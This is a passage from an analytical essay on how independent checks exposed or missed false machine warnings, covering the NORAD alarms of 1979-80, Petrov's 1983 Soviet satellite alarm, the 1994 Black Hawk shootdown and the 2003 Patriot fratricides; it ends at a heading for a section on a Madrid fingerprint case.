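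Before the alarm, NORAD had asked for a separate computer system for testing. Its officers told Hart that the request had failed for "lack of funds". Afterwards the Air Force set up an off-site test facility for $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), an audit by the General Accounting Office, which investigates spending for Congress.

Sources also disagree about whether American nuclear forces went on higher alert. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been involved and that nobody had ordered higher readiness for any nuclear force. The Union of Concerned Scientists writes that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft, and Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, also says that bomber and missile forces were on full alert. Brown's memo carries more weight because it was secret and dates from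 the same month. But he was also defending his department's system, and the documents here do not settle the disagreement.

Robert Gates, later Secretary of Defense, told the best-known story about these alarms in his memoirs, which the National Security Archive quotes. Odom telephoned Brzezinski at three in the morning to report about 250 Soviet missiles. Brzezinski, who knew that the President would have between three and seven minutes to order retaliation, asked for confirmation. Odom called again and said the number was 2,200. One minute before Brzezinski meant to telephone the President, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

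The Archive dates the call to 9 November 1979, and Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. The hour of the call fits June, when the alarm began at about 2:26 a.m. in Washington, but UPI (2019) puts the November alarm at 3 a.m. too. NTI's *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979), a summary of a press report from the time, gives only "yesterday morning". However, Gates blamed the alarm on exercise tapes, which is the explanation for the November alarm. He may have merged the two events.

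Whichever night it was, Brzezinski asked whether the attack was real, and the second call gave him a higher missile count, probably from the same computers. Only the third call clearly gave him independent evidence of whether it was.

Accounts differ even on how long the alarm lasted. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* states that test data flowed for three minutes and that NORAD took eight minutes to declare that no attack was under way. Brown gave a figure of under six minutes. The two accounts may have used different start or end points.

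### Test data again, in March 1980

Brown assured Carter that the November accident could not happen again, because nobody could now connect the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned. Within four months, test data twice entered the system by other paths as real data. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes both cases.

On 5 March the computer of a new PAVE PAWS radar, not yet in service, misidentified a simulated target as real and reported it to NORAD. On 6 March NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon were taking part in a test of satellite data when an operator at a ground station in Australia set a switch incorrectly. The station then transmitted test data as real.

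NORAD called a missile display conference on each occasion, but nobody was misled for long and no forces moved. All participants in the 6 March test had received 72 hours' notice. They had an open voice line to one another, and lights in NORAD's command centre showed that a test was in progress. The officers could judge the alarm independently because neither the advance notice nor the voice line passed through the computers under test.

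The same event shows that the direct feeds can carry the same false data as NORAD's picture. In November the false data entered at NORAD, so the satellite display at SAC did not show them. On 6 March they entered at a satellite ground station. Without the advance notice, an officer who compared NORAD's picture with the direct satellite data would probably have found that they matched. He would then have needed radar data to see that both were wrong. The Soviet alarm of 1983 also began in the satellite system.

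### 3 June 1980: numbers that did not agree

NORAD continuously sent messages to the other posts to check that the lines were working. These had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in the spaces for the number of missiles. They were assembled by a communications multiplexer, a small computer that turned the results of NORAD's analysis into messages. In the spring of 1980, a faulty 46-cent chip in the multiplexer began to replace some of the zeros with 2s at random.

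The fault occurred after the analysis, so it did not affect NORAD's own screen, which received its information by another route. NORAD's officers also could not see what their computers were sending to everyone else.

The first sign came on 28 May, when SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds and the alternate centre in Maryland briefly showed 9,000, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Brown to Carter. Nobody took alert action, and NORAD began a technical investigation.

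On 3 June the trouble lasted longer. At about 2:26 a.m. SAC's display showed two submarine missiles. It showed more 18 seconds later, and the count quickly reached 200. No other post had any warning on its screen. SAC's staff telephoned NORAD, where officers had no indication of a launch. In less than two minutes SAC had also ordered its alert crews to go to their bombers and tankers and start the engines. The display then cleared, and SAC told the crews to shut the engines down but stay in the aircraft.

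Six minutes after the first false display, SAC's screen showed 2,020 land-based missiles in data supposedly from BMEWS. Six minutes later, the Pentagon's screen showed 200 missiles, and the senior duty officer there called a missile display conference. Shortly afterwards, 220 land-based missiles appeared, all of which had supposedly already landed. The officer then raised the meeting to a threat assessment conference.

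In response, the Pacific Command prepared its airborne command post for take-off, as the procedure required. The aircraft took off even though NORAD's commander had already confirmed that there was no threat. It stayed in the air for several hours, according to the National Security Archive. The President's airborne command post taxied into position but did not take off. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display, and SAC ended its alert a minute later.

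Hart and Goldwater report that all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were false, and that the officers had three grounds:

- The sensors showed no missiles.
- The displays followed no logical pattern or sequence that a missile attack would produce.
- The posts were receiving significantly different numbers.

The absence of sensor reports was the strongest of these, because it bore directly on whether missiles were in the air. It was also easy to notice. Brown explained that the sensor indications appeared on the same boards as the computer's output, so the duty officers suspected a false alarm from the beginning.

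An officer could see the lack of pattern in the display itself. In the terms of the earlier model, this fault left a trace, which made a careful reader less likely to accept the warning. An officer in an undamaged building would have reason to doubt a display showing that all the missiles had landed.

Disagreement between the posts proved that something in the system was broken, because all four should have had the same data. They could disagree only because the chip corrupted each post's messages differently. Suppose the fault gave each of three zeros an even chance of becoming a 2, independently for each of two posts. The two posts would then have shown the same number one time in eight. If the fault had been earlier, in the analysis, they would have shown the same number every time, as they did in November.

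In *Missile Warning Incident*, Brzezinski told Carter that the two computer systems he had asked about were connected, but that the connection had apparently not made them behave alike. Carter also wanted to know what had triggered the display, which nobody knew at that point.

### 6 June 1980: the same fault again

After 3 June, NORAD changed its software to detect the error if it returned. It also ran its computers in the same configuration as on the night of the alarm, hoping to reproduce and locate the fault. The fault returned on the afternoon of 6 June, and the new software did not detect it in time.

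SAC's display showed 2,000 land-based missiles. Within seconds, the Pentagon's display showed 6 and the alternate centre's showed 2,020. SAC again sent crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The Pentagon called a missile display conference after two minutes, and NORAD immediately declared that it had no confidence in the displays. SAC ended its alert after 17 minutes.

GAO lists a threat assessment conference for that day, apparently by mistake. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), which Odom's office produced the same day, describes a response below that level. Hart and Goldwater do not include a conference for that day in their count.

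The chip may not be the whole explanation. Counts of 9,000 and 6 contain no 2s, so a fault that only replaced zeros with 2s could not have produced them. Brown later told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspected circuit fail again in tests. The engineers who analysed the failures still concluded that the chip was the cause.

### Whether the human part worked

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the country had in no way been close to nuclear war. The equipment had produced false information, and "the human part correctly evaluated it". They considered SAC's alert prudent because bombers have only minutes to escape and starting their engines is a much smaller step than ordering an attack. Brown agreed. Time quotes him assuring Carter that there was "no chance" of irretrievable action on ambiguous computer information.

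This seems right about what the officers believed. They recognized the error quickly, and nobody called a missile attack conference. But besides their own judgment, they had sensor data that had not passed through the faulty multiplexer. If they had seen only NORAD's display, they would still have had the odd patterns to go on in June, but very little in November.

The officers' actions are harder to defend. They had direct evidence from satellites and radars that nothing was in the air, yet a display of random numbers kept an alert going for half an hour on 3 June and led to a higher-level conference. Hart and Goldwater explain that the Pentagon's duty officer called this conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. This was an odd way to end an alarm, because calling the conference automatically set more aircraft in motion. On 6 June SAC sent its crews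 out again, three days after the same display had proved worthless and while NORAD was trying to make the fault recur.

In both cases the display seems to have had too much influence on what people did, and much of that influence came from the rules. SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bomber and tanker force upon any indication of missile attack, so he had to act on a display even if he doubted it. This was not quite automation bias, since he could follow the instructions without believing the warning, but the effect on the crews was the same.

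The senators found "an air of confusion" after the officers had decided that the data were false, and wondered whether the posts could have handled a real attack that began with stray data. They also asked whether any checklist could cover every situation, and whether training gave controllers the right balance between checklists and judgment. Brown worried that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a real one.

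Luck also played a part. Officers found it persuasive that the sensors detected no missiles, and no real launches happened to be under way at the time. Sagan has argued that the alarms could have turned out worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis. If the chip had failed during the Kuril Islands launches in March, for instance, the satellites would have detected real missiles, and officers would have had to decide whether these were the missiles shown on the false display.

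An alert triggered by a false alarm can also give the other side real aircraft movements to detect. Journalists asked the Pentagon what would happen if Soviet duty officers saw the American alert on their own warning systems, and an unnamed defence official replied that he hoped the Soviet system had the same safeguards. Moscow had already protested about the November alarm. According to Odom's *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, Brezhnev complained that, by the reports he had seen, neither Carter nor the Secretary of Defense had learned of it at the time.

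### The repairs

Most of the repairs after June 1980 made NORAD's messages match its own analysis more reliably. New software traced each message through its preparation to check that the output matched the input. Engineers also added a cyclic redundancy check, in which the sender calculates a short code from a message's contents and the receiver repeats the calculation. If a digit has changed in transit, the two codes will almost certainly differ.

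NORAD also gained a display of what it was sending to the other posts. The messages used to check the lines no longer had the same format as an attack warning with zero missiles, so a stray digit could not turn one into a report of an attack. An alarm would sound at NORAD if the system sent out a count of attacking missiles. According to GAO, NORAD's commander now had to release all outgoing warning messages.

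These changes addressed the fault of June 1980 well, but they would have done little on 9 November 1979, when NORAD's messages accurately copied a false picture. The messages would have passed the redundancy check, and the new display would have shown NORAD's officers the same attack already on their screens. The protection against a repeat of November was the separate test facility, which keeps simulated attacks away from the live system.

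SAC, by contrast, changed its duty officer's instructions. He no longer had to alert the bombers on any indication of attack. Under most conditions, he now had to compare the data coming directly from the sensors with the data from NORAD first. The sensor data had been on his board all along, but now he was instructed to use it as an independent check. This check would have helped in November as well as June, because it did not depend on knowing where the fault was. It would not have helped against a false signal from the satellites themselves, which would have appeared in both sets of data.

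If a real attack destroyed or disabled a direct feed, waiting to make the comparison would delay the bombers. That may be why the instruction applied only under most conditions. Hart and Goldwater described the instruction as an interim change.

Another repair removed one of the clues that had exposed the June error, the differences between the command centres' displays. NORAD moved its warning work to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software, which was a sound way to avoid the faulty multiplexer. Brown noted that in this mode all the command centres would receive the same information. This reduces confusion and prevents a stray number at one post from putting its crews on alert. But a fault inside NORAD's computer would appear identically everywhere, as in November.

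The posts also got permanently open voice circuits so that officers could quickly identify a false display, for example by telling one another that the satellites had detected nothing.

The senators recommended an organisational safeguard: keeping the job of deciding whether the country was under attack separate from the job of responding, though they admitted that the question had received little formal study. NORAD's judgment remained central in later practice. *Defensive Watch*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes a routine launch that leads to a missile display conference, where NORAD's command director tells everyone whether North America is under threat. The other posts then have his assessment and can use the direct data to check it.

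| | 9 November 1979 | 3 and 6 June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Point of entry | NORAD's live missile warning computers | The multiplexer that turned NORAD's analysis into messages |
| NORAD's own screen | Showed the attack | Stayed clear |
| Coherence | A realistic mass attack | Numbers that changed at random and followed no logical sequence |
| Agreement between posts | The same attack at each post | Different numbers at different times |
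| What disproved the alarm | Working satellites and radars showed no missiles | Working sensors showed no missiles, and the displays made no sense and contradicted one another |
| Aircraft that responded | Ten fighters and the President's airborne command post took off; accounts differ on the bombers | Bomber and tanker crews started engines on both days; the Pacific airborne command post took off on 3 June |

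## The Soviet satellite alarm of 1983, and what the three alarms show

In the American alarms, satellites and radars exposed an error in NORAD's computers, but on 26 September 1983 the error arose in a Soviet satellite system. Shortly after midnight, a computer in a Soviet bunker reported that the United States had launched a missile, and soon four more. The officer in charge, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the alarm was false, before any radar could have shown whether he was right.

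### The night at Serpukhov-15

The bunker, Serpukhov-15, was about 70 km south-west of Moscow and controlled the Soviet early-warning satellites, called Oko ("eye"). The satellites could detect a burning rocket motor against black space but not against the surface of the Earth, so they watched the American missile fields from the side, at the edge of the Earth's disc (Podvig, 2002, *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*).

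This angle was also meant to prevent false alarms. Sunlight reflected from clouds had to cross a long stretch of atmosphere, which absorbs most of it at the wavelengths the sensors used. But when the alarm sounded that night, the satellite Cosmos 1382, Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana and the sun were in line. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, suggest that high clouds over the base acted as mirrors, with too little air above them to absorb the glare. They call this a guess. It fits the Soviet investigation's finding, reported by Podvig (2025) in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, that the software had processed the signal incorrectly in difficult lighting.

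Petrov knew that software well. He was deputy head of the department that wrote its algorithms, and he regularly took 12-hour shifts in the bunker to keep up with the system, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), which relies mainly on the journalist David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand*. Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* quotes Petrov telling Hoffman that the crew spent the first 15 seconds "in a state of shock". While he juggled telephones and an intercom, another officer shouted at him to stay calm and do his job.

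The computer first reported one launch from Malmstrom. After it counted several launches, it raised the alarm to a "missile attack" warning. The crew checked the equipment and the software and found no malfunction. Operators also looked at the satellite's pictures, which did not confirm a launch. Petrov then reported to the command centre of the early-warning army, the next level up, that he judged the alarm false. In one interview he said he had called after two minutes. According to Hoffman, he decided in less than five.

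### Petrov's grounds

Petrov's superiors had told him many times that an American attack would be massive, but the computer showed only five missiles. "When people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles," he said later. He also thought a surprise attack was unlikely. Podvig (2003) explains in *Russian Early-Warning System and Danger of Inadvertent Launch* that Soviet officers generally expected hours or days of crisis before any nuclear war. That expectation was less reassuring in September 1983, because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner that month, killing 269 people.

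The small number of missiles could be strong evidence of a false alarm. Suppose that one real attack in 1,000 would begin with so few missiles, while half of all false alarms would show so few. Seeing five missiles instead of hundreds would then divide the odds of an attack by 500. Petrov's expectation of a larger attack did not come from the satellite or its software, so it gave him independent grounds for doubting them.

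But it depended on the briefings being accurate. A few missiles could also be the start of a larger attack. The single research rocket that Russian radars detected off Norway in January 1995 resembled a missile that could blind the radars with a high-altitude explosion before the main attack. A second officer at Serpukhov-15 would presumably have had the same briefings as Petrov. If the Americans had planned to open with a small strike, both men would have been wrong for the same reason, even though neither had relied on the screen.

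Petrov had reason to distrust Oko. The military had accepted it for service only in December 1982, and he knew that it had flaws. It had given false alarms before, and only seven of its first 13 satellites, launched between 1972 and 1979, had worked for more than 100 days. The satellites carried explosive charges that went off if a satellite lost contact with the ground, and these charges destroyed 11 of the first 31.

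An alarm is weaker evidence of an attack when the system often raises false ones. If false alarms are ten times as frequent as the designers claim, the likelihood ratio of any alarm is a tenth of the claimed value. Petrov was therefore right to give this alarm less weight, but the same distrust would have made him slower to believe a warning of a real attack.

Other sensors did not confirm the alarm. Besides its main telescope, each satellite had several smaller ones, which probably gave the operators a wide view of the Earth in infrared and visible light. Their pictures came from the same spacecraft but did not depend on the algorithm that had classified the flashes as missiles. The operators therefore had a partly independent basis for judging the alarm, much like an American duty officer who could see sensor data that had not passed through NORAD's computers. The published accounts do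 not establish how reliably the operators could have seen a real launch in these pictures, so it is unclear how strongly the absence of visible missiles counted against the alarm.

It is also unclear how much the pictures influenced Petrov. PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), a sceptical Russian essay, points out that his interviews conflict. In some he said he was forbidden to use the operators' information, and in others he said their failure to confirm the launch helped him decide.

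### What radar could have shown

Petrov later gave the empty radar screens as another reason, according to Russia Matters. Physics Today's *nuclear false alarm* also includes them among his reasons, but notes that the radars would not have picked up missiles until minutes later.

A radar on Soviet territory could not detect a missile from Montana until it had risen above the horizon. Forden and colleagues estimate that the radars gave Soviet leaders at most 15 minutes' warning, compared with perhaps 30 from the satellites. The radars would therefore have detected the missiles about 15 minutes after launch, but Petrov reported within five. The radar screens would have been empty then even if an attack had been under way, so they were no evidence either way.

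The Soviet Union had built over-the-horizon radars to close this gap. They bounced signals off the upper atmosphere and were supposed to detect launches on American territory almost immediately, but Podvig found that they never played a significant role. The working network consisted of older radars at six sites around the edge of the country and the radars of Moscow's missile defences. Two newer stations, at Pechora and Gabala, began operating only in 1984 and 1985.

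Even after 15 minutes, empty radar screens would have been weaker evidence against an attack by five missiles than against one by 500. The radar network had gaps to the north and north-west. Its designers accepted them because they wanted to detect a massive attack, which some of the radars were bound to pick up.

Soviet planners had intended to use dual phenomenology, but Podvig (1994) wrote that the Soviet Union could not follow this principle strictly because it never completed the radar network. Petrov had to judge the satellite warning during the minutes when the satellites were the only layer that could detect anything. *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* (Sweeney, 2022) reports that he did not relax until the missiles should have landed.

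After the alarm, engineers changed the software to filter out such reflections. In 1984 the Soviet Union apparently also began keeping a satellite over the eastern Atlantic to watch the same missile fields from a different angle. A mirror-like reflection is visible only from certain directions, so such a satellite could have exposed the 1983 error. It would be less useful against a fault in software that processed the data from both angles.

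### How much depended on Petrov

In the popular version, Petrov prevented a nuclear war by keeping the alarm to himself. Kimball repeats Petrov's later statement that he refused to pass the alert to Moscow. Podvig rejects the popular version in a post for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project. He does not doubt Petrov's honesty and adds that, as far as he knows, Petrov never claimed to have saved the world. His objections concern what happened higher in the chain of command.

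Petrov could not have kept the alarm to himself, because the computer sent it up the chain of command automatically. The alarm apparently reached the central command post of the General Staff, as other false alarms did fairly regularly. When Petrov called his superiors, he told them what he thought of a warning that was already on its way to them.

At least three levels of assessment were above him: the command centres of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff. Podvig is certain that one of them would have recognised the alarm as false. If none had, the General Staff would have called a conference of the political and military leaders, who could have issued a "preliminary command". In peacetime, the Soviet command system was physically unable to transmit a launch order. The preliminary command would have enabled it to transmit one, but would not have launched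 anything.

The General Staff would then have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. The leaders could order a launch only after explosions were detected, and they might still have decided against it, for example if a single warhead had exploded and they thought it was an accident. The military called this posture a "deep second strike". In the early 1980s it began preparing to launch missiles while an attack was still under way, but the procedure still required explosions first.

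Podvig gives two reasons for this caution. The Soviet Union had no radars close to American territory, so its leaders would have had too little time to act safely on a warning. They also expected enough of their forces to survive an attack to strike back. Under the assumptions in one Soviet document, only about 15% of mobile missile launchers would survive, but these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

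Waiting for explosions was an independent check on the satellite warning, because the sunlight on clouds that can trigger a false alarm in an infrared sensor cannot set off a nuclear weapon. The check had a severe drawback, since it could confirm a real attack only after the first warheads had exploded.

Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer who became a scholar of nuclear command, was more alarmed. Blair (2014) wrote that the Soviet Union followed the United States in adopting an "accident-prone" policy of launch on warning, which allowed it to launch missiles when satellites and radars indicated an attack. If he was right, a false alarm that the command centres failed to catch could have started a war before anything had exploded on Soviet territory.

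The two men disagree about what Soviet leaders would have done with a warning alone, and the evidence is thin. Podvig says that documents on Soviet accidents are "virtually nonexistent", so he relies mostly on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. He accepts that the system made launch on warning technically possible. In 2000 he and his co-authors called the 1983 alarm "all but disastrous" and said it was unclear who had authority to launch at the time.

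Podvig's later account is probably the better guide to what the Soviet military planned, because it explains each step of the procedure and why the planners chose it. Frightened leaders might still have used the faster option. The disagreement matters less for this alarm, since the policy Blair describes used radars as well as satellites, and the radars would have detected nothing.

A PIR Center essay goes further than Podvig and calls the episode an "ordinary routine moment". Vasily Lata, a retired lieutenant general, told the essay's author that the satellite system was still on trial and not yet part of the control loop. The essay also says that Petrov's duty was to report the alarm, not to analyse it. But the military set up a high-level commission that reported to the minister of defence, which it is unlikely to have done for a routine event.

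Podvig still credits Petrov with courage for telling a higher command centre that the computer was wrong, because the system's designers were proud that a computer assessed the warnings instead of a person. Chatham House thinks Petrov's report calmed a situation that could have led to a preliminary command. Podvig considers a preliminary command the worst plausible result, but says nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had stayed silent or confirmed the attack.

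Much would have depended on whether the officers above Petrov examined other evidence or trusted Serpukhov-15. He expected them to trust it. He told the BBC that if he had reported an attack, "nobody would have said a word against it". If he was right, the levels above him would have been a series of primed checks, and three of them might have added little to his judgment.

Two earlier incidents suggest that Soviet officers did not always defer to the system. In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent about 30 command centres of the missile forces an order to go on combat alert. One centre obeyed, but the others recognised the mistake. In January 1978 a radar commander showing his equipment to a visiting party official ran training data through the live computer. An attack from China appeared at every higher command centre, including the General Staff's. The early-warning army called off the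 alarm about seven minutes before the supposed impact.

### What three good outcomes can prove

None of the three alarms tested a two-person rule. Petrov had a crew around him but made the judgment alone, and in the American alarms, command posts checked with one another. The records therefore do not show what happens when two officers at one display must agree before they confirm an attack.

Petrov's own view gives some idea of what a second officer might have added. Thirty years later, he was still convinced that any of his colleagues would have reported a real attack. Suppose he was slightly too pessimistic, and one officer in ten would have rejected the alarm. A lone officer chosen at random would then have confirmed it 90% of the time, and two officers judging separately would both have confirmed it 81% of the time. Doubling the staff would have brought only a small improvement, and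 a view from another angle would probably have helped more.

In all three alarms, the officers rejected a false warning with the help of information that had not passed through the faulty part of the system. In 1979 and 1980 this was mainly data from separate sensors, and in 1983 it was mainly what Petrov knew about war and about his own equipment.

Whether a source is independent depends on where the fault lies. In *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, Forden compares these alarms with the one caused by a Norwegian rocket in 1995, and credits satellites with settling all of them except the 1983 alarm, which a satellite caused. An officer who had learned from the American alarms to trust satellites over computers would have been misled at Serpukhov-15.

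Knowledge from outside the machine is also less dependable than a working sensor. Petrov knew what an attack ought to look like, but not whether missiles were in the air. Forden thinks the Soviet Union might have launched its missiles by mistake if the sunlight had produced hundreds of false launches instead of five. Podvig's account of the procedure makes that unlikely, but the larger number would certainly have removed Petrov's best argument. The test data at NORAD in November 1979 showed an attack of that size, but the American officers had sensors that contradicted it.

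All three alarms ended well, but three successes are very weak evidence of how often such checks fail. If they failed 63% of the time, three successes in a row would still happen about once in 20 tries. Showing with the same confidence that the failure rate is below 1% would take about 300 successes and no failures. None of the 147 American conferences on possible threats in 1979 and early 1980 led anyone to confirm an attack. But most of those probably began with real heat sources that working sensors could track, so they provide little evidence of how officers respond to a convincing false picture.

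The sample is also biased, because a failure that led to nuclear war might have left nobody to study it. Historians would therefore find only good outcomes among the most dangerous alarms, whether the checks were excellent or poor. Smaller failures are more informative because people survive to record them. Examples are the Soviet command centre that obeyed the mistaken order and the American bomber crews who started their engines because of a faulty chip.

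All three warnings were false, so an officer who dismissed every alarm without looking at it would have been right each time. The cases therefore cannot show whether Petrov or the Americans would have recognised a real attack, and a stricter rule of agreement makes missing one more likely.

Most of what is known about Petrov's reasoning comes from interviews he gave after 1993, when a retired general made the alarm public. By then everyone knew he had been right. He described his decision both as a gut feeling and as a conclusion from several reasons. One of those reasons, the empty radar screens, could not have helped him in the first five minutes. He may have remembered later reassurance as an earlier reason, as people easily do.

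Others had motives too. Petrov believed that the investigators wanted to blame him to protect the system's designers, and the American officials who praised their duty officers were defending their own departments. An officer who wrongly confirmed an alarm that a superior then cancelled would have had little reason to give interviews. Podvig is fairly confident that the most serious Soviet incidents are known, but a mistake of that kind could easily have stayed secret.

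## Second checks that failed in the field

The smaller failures that investigators have studied include several friendly-fire shootings and a wrongful arrest. In each case, someone besides the first decision-maker was in a position to object. There was also evidence that the decision was wrong, though it did not always reach the people making it.

### The wingman's answer over northern Iraq

On 14 April 1994, two American F-15 fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The fighter pilots were enforcing a no-fly zone and mistook the helicopters for Iraqi Hinds. GAO's report to Congress, *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), examined the Air Force's inquiry.

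The fighters were supposed to search the zone each day before other aircraft entered it. The day's flight schedule gave no times for the helicopters, only the words "as required". Neither pilot knew that friendly helicopters were already there. When their radars picked up two slow contacts, the pilots could check their identity electronically, ask the controllers, or go and look.

Identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment sends a coded radio signal, and a friendly aircraft's transponder replies automatically. The lead pilot got a friendly reply in Mode IV, the secure mode, but it lasted only about a second, and he later attributed it to an equipment "anomaly". He tried twice more and got no reply. The wingman tried once and also got no reply, according to the accident board president's opinion, reproduced in the printed edition of the same report, GAO's *Review of USAF Investigation of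 Fratricide Incident*.

The brief answer deserved more weight than the silences. A friendly transponder can fail to answer for many reasons, such as a mountain in the way, but an Iraqi helicopter should almost never produce a valid secure reply. Suppose a friendly aircraft answers half the time, and an enemy aircraft appears to answer once in 1,000 attempts. A friendly aircraft is then about 125 times as likely as an enemy to produce one answer followed by two silences. Nobody knows the true rates, but they would have to be very different for the silences to outweigh the answer.

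The lack of a reply on the wingman's equipment may have had nothing to do with whether the aircraft were friendly. When technicians tested the equipment a few days later, it could not display Mode IV signals from their test set, although laboratories afterwards found no fault that would have affected its performance. If it had the same problem in flight, it would have shown no reply even from a friendly aircraft.

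Controllers aboard an AWACS, a radar aircraft flying over Turkey, had better information. They knew that the Black Hawks had entered the zone. Their equipment began to receive friendly IFF signals from the helicopters about seven minutes before the shooting. The signals were continuous for two minutes, and then the fighters and helicopters appeared too close together on the screens to tell apart. The pilots twice reported unknown contacts, but the controllers never mentioned the Black Hawks. The board found no evidence that the controllers had noticed the signals. They did not routinely track the helicopters, which they did not consider part of the air operation. The helicopter crews were on a different radio frequency and did not hear the pilots' calls.

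That left the visual check, for which each pilot flew past the helicopters once. The lead pilot looked for three to four seconds, and the wingman, who was further away, for two to three. The board concluded that the pilots were unlikely to see the helicopters' markings at their speed, height and distance. Neither had received adequate recent training in recognising aircraft, and neither realised that the helicopters were carrying fuel tanks rather than weapons. The lead pilot told GAO he had assumed the helicopters were Iraqi because they were in the middle of Iraq.

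The wingman saw the helicopters himself, so his evidence did not come from his leader. But he had an equally poor view and the same false expectation. Suppose each pilot started with odds of 100 to one that any helicopter there was Iraqi, and each glimpse was twice as probable from a Black Hawk as from a Hind. One glimpse would lower the odds to 50 to one, and a second, independent glimpse would lower them to 25 to one. Even if the pilots had pooled their observations perfectly, they would still have been wrongly confident that the helicopters were Iraqi.

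After his pass, the lead pilot asked the wingman to confirm that the helicopters were Hinds. The wingman had seen two helicopters but had not positively identified them. He answered "Tally two", which he later said meant only that he could see two helicopters. The accident board thought the lead pilot had reasonably taken this to mean that the wingman had independently seen two Hinds. The wingman did not correct him, and then shot down one of the helicopters on the lead pilot's instruction.

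After a later hearing on charges against the wingman, the investigating officer concluded that the lead pilot had probably announced the attack to the AWACS before the wingman answered. He thought this would have relieved the wingman of the duty to identify the helicopters himself. The Air Force dropped the charges but reprimanded both pilots. The wingman had given the same account three times, beginning in his cockpit 45 minutes after the shooting, which counts in its favour, but he was also facing a charge of negligent homicide.

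The two versions imply different failures. If the board was right, the lead pilot mistook a vague answer for confirmation, and a set phrase requiring the wingman to name the aircraft might have exposed the misunderstanding. If the investigating officer was right, better wording would have come too late, because the lead pilot had already decided.

The wingman stayed silent although he was a lieutenant colonel who commanded the squadron and the lead pilot was a captain. The mission director said the pilots had enough time to fly back to Turkish airspace, refuel and return before the helicopters could leave the zone. The wingman later said, "We should have taken another pass", but added that he had been comfortable with the decision at the time. The task force commander suspected that the pilots had rushed because of rivalry with F-16 pilots, who had scored the operation's only fighter kill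 and had two aircraft due 10 to 15 minutes after them.

About a week earlier, a second check in the same operation had worked. An officer aboard the AWACS, known as the Airborne Command Element, overheard F-15 pilots preparing to attack an Iraqi aircraft. He had determined that the aircraft was outside the no-fly zone and suspected a trap. He told the pilots to stop, but they ignored several calls. They obeyed when he ordered them back to their patrol point or their base. This officer had information that the pilots lacked and the authority to overrule them. The pilots resented it, and that evening several questioned whether he was a "combat player". But the director of air operations backed him and told the F-15 unit's representative that his word was final.

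On 14 April the officer in that post knew of the intercept but did not step in. He was worried about an Iraqi trap and did not expect the pilots to fire so quickly. The rules required the pilots to report the unknown aircraft to him directly, but they had not done so. GAO thought it was hard to say whether a direct report would have changed the outcome. This seems fair, since the controllers around him had missed the friendly signals too.

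Leveson, Allen and Storey analysed the accident as systems engineers and describe such events as failures of control at each level of an organisation, not only in the cockpit. Many of the immediate corrections fit that view. The task force put the helicopters' flight times on the daily schedule, gave them radios that could reach the fighters, and required spoken confirmation that each aircraft's Mode IV was working before it entered the zone. It also painted white stripes on the helicopters' rotor blades. These changes gave the two fighter pilots better evidence instead of adding a third pilot to the formation.

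### Patriot crews and the software's label

In Iraq in 2003, a computer made the first wrong identification in two incidents that killed three airmen. The computer was part of Patriot, an American air-defence system whose software classifies the objects that its radar tracks. On the night of 22 March, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. On 2 April, two Patriot missiles brought down a US Navy F/A-18 (The Register, 2004). The system had classified one aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars and the other as a ballistic missile, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Secretary of Defense.

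The board's full report is secret, and its public summary does not explain who in a battery checked whom. The summary does describe a system that ran largely automatically and operators who were trained to trust its software. Any second operator who looked at the same track would have found it already labelled as a missile.

The design made sense for a heavy missile attack, when nobody has time to discuss each track. But in the Iraq war, nine ballistic missiles threatened the areas that Patriot was defending, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The batteries engaged all nine missiles and the two coalition aircraft, so 18% of their 11 engagements were against their own side. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory gives the same percentage and calls it unacceptable.

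Yet two aircraft in 41,000 sorties is only about one in 20,000. Many sorties never came near a battery, but others crossed the view of several, and the board thought the number of possible observations ran into the millions. An operator could therefore watch the software handle friendly aircraft correctly day after day and reasonably come to trust it. His colleague, who had the same experience, would have come to trust it too. But when the operator fired at something the software had classified as a missile, he would still have had nearly one chance in five of hitting an ally.

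Much of the better evidence held outside the battery did not reach it. AWACS aircraft and Aegis warships had their own radars, but the board found that the communication links, and the ability to match one radar's tracks with another's, were "simply not there". A battery's closest connection was to its battalion headquarters, and in some cases even that was weak. Mode IV, the secure identification mode that had failed to protect the Black Hawks, performed "very poorly", as it had in many training exercises. The board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it.

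Habit also played a part. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot control officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to follow friendly and enemy aircraft had "atrophied". The Register reports that the British findings similarly linked the loss of the Tornado to a failure of its IFF system and to inexperienced American troops who relied heavily on technology and lacked equipment that might have helped them identify the aircraft.

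The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control over the system's major actions and better information about the aircraft around them. The two proposals depend on each other because more control gives operators time to doubt a label, but they need information besides the label to tell that it is wrong.

### The fingerprint from Madrid

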